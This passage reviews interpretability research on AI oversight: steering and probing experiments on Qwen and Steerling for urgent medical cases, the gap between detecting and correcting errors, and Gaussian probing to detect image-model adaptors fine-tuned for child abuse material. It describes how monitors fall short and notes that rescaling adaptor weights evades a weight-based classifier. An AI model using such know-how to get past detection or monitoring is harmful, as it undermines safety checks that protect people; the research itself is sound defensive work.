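| Intervention | Missed cases corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling, urgent-case concepts switched off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling, random concepts switched off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, SAE features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, difference of means at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
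| Qwen, difference of means at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, difference of means at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Qwen, random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |

(The differences of means compare detected with missed urgent cases.)

In Steerling, the only diffusion language model in these tests, named concepts gave no more control than random ones. Nearly all of its concept activations were close to zero, so most of the relevant information probably passed through the part of the model without named concepts. On Qwen, strong steering had a real but limited effect, correcting about a quarter of the missed cases with little harm. The random direction did more harm than good at strength 5 and was not tested at strength 10.

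The gap between what Qwen's activations contain and what it writes is probably smaller than these numbers suggest, for three reasons:

- Basu and colleagues used a list of keywords to decide whether a reply recommended urgent action. A refined version raised Qwen's detection rate from 45 to 73 per cent. By that count, about 40 of the 79 missed cases needed no correction.
- Doctors wrote 132 of the 144 urgent cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that recognised only the source of the text would already reach an AUROC of about 0.83.
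- Basu and colleagues trained the SAE on only 62,662 tokens, and about 1,455 of its features were active per token. That is far from sparse, so its complete failure says little about better SAEs.

They conclude that oversight based on interpretability gives weaker guarantees than people commonly assume. They also suggest using the probe as an independent monitor that sends doubtful cases to a person, which requires only detection.

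Other work finds the same pattern with different methods. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) studied errors such as wrong units in a calculation. After the wrong value was replaced, the rate at which a probe flagged an error fell from at least 96 per cent to between 32 and 39 per cent, but accuracy did not rise in proportion. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) compared several kinds of method and found that interventions during generation were best at detecting false statements but poor at correcting them. Methods that draw on external knowledge corrected them better, which fits the idea that a model often lacks the right answer.

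*MEND* (2026) reports a partial exception in vision. It studies world models, which predict how a scene will develop, and derives one internal signal that detects errors, locates them in the image and corrects some. The correction reduced errors in the model's internal representation, but no one has yet tested whether it would make a robot or other controller act better.

### A check that text often lacks

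Visible results are also an advantage. A label for an SAE feature may reflect only the dataset that researchers used to write it. Steering with the feature tests the label causally, and Jørgensen and Hansen argue that this makes steering, which they call "controlled damage" to the model, valuable to researchers even when it is useless in a product. The test is easy to interpret in images. If a feature labelled "sneakers" puts sneakers on a person, the label describes at least part of what the feature does.

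People can also see many side effects immediately in a picture, such as when "rusty" changed the shed as well as the shovel. Someone has to read a long text to find an unwanted change, and researchers usually leave that to a language model. Jørgensen and Hansen found several replies that clearly contained the requested concept but received 0 points for it from AxBench's judge. Some steering scores for text are therefore too low because of a mistake that a person looking at an image would seldom make.

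Most large image studies use CLIP or another classifier, rather than people, to judge the results. Being able to see the effect of steering therefore helps most in small studies, where a person looks at each image, but those studies are too small to measure how often a method fails.

### Assessing a model without generating anything

The strongest counterexample to the argument involves image models but no steering. In *Evaluation without Generation*, Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) wanted to find out whether someone had fine-tuned an image model to produce child sexual abuse material. Nobody can lawfully test this by generating images in the United States and several other jurisdictions. Platforms that host fine-tuned image models also receive far too many to test by hand. CivitAI reports hundreds of thousands of new LoRA adaptors in a single month.

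Their method, Gaussian probing, examines an adaptor in four steps:

1. Add the adaptor to the original model and feed the model random noise, without writing any prompt.
2. Run the denoising steps and record the activations at a few chosen layers, without turning the result into an image.
3. Average the activations over the steps and over many samples of noise.
4. Give the averages to a simple classifier trained on adaptors of known types.

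The work on steering faces contributed directly to a safety tool, because the tool's choice of layers started from h-space. The tool used h-space together with other layers for Stable Diffusion 1.5, and one layer from each third of the transformer for FLUX.1-dev.

An obvious alternative to Gaussian probing is to train the classifier on the adaptor's weights. On 1,118 SDXL adaptors from CivitAI, half of them trained on adult content, the two methods did about equally well. But adult adaptors tended to have larger weights, and the weight classifier relied on this. When Suriyakumar and colleagues rescaled all the weights to the same size, the weight classifier's AUROC fell from 0.920 to 0.832, while Gaussian probing's rose from 0.924 to 0.943. Someone trying to evade detection could easily rescale the weights.

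For the main test, authorised organisations provided access to adaptors specialised for abuse material. The researchers neither handled nor generated such material themselves. The classifier had to separate these adaptors from harmless and adult ones:

| Model | Abuse-specialised adaptors | Detected | Harmless adaptors wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 18 | under 1% |
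| SDXL | 34 | 34 | under 1% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 74 | 4.2% |

The higher error rate on Flux may come from using only 4 noise samples per adaptor instead of 512. Suriyakumar and colleagues don't claim near-perfect detection in practice, and they tested too few adaptors to support such a claim. A method that misses one adaptor in ten would still catch all 18 about 15 per cent of the time. At an error rate of 4.2 per cent, 100,000 harmless uploads would produce 4,200 false alarms for someone to review.

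This result weakens the argument's conclusion, since nobody could check the property of interest in an image. Success was possible because the researchers had known examples of harmful adaptors to train on and only had to detect a property, not change it. Known examples of deceptive models are much harder to obtain.

The method doesn't show that a model lacks a capability either. It detects adaptors trained directly on harmful material, but does not cover harmful abilities that arise when users combine several adaptors or merge models. Several studies have also found that concepts can persist in image models after attempts to remove them.
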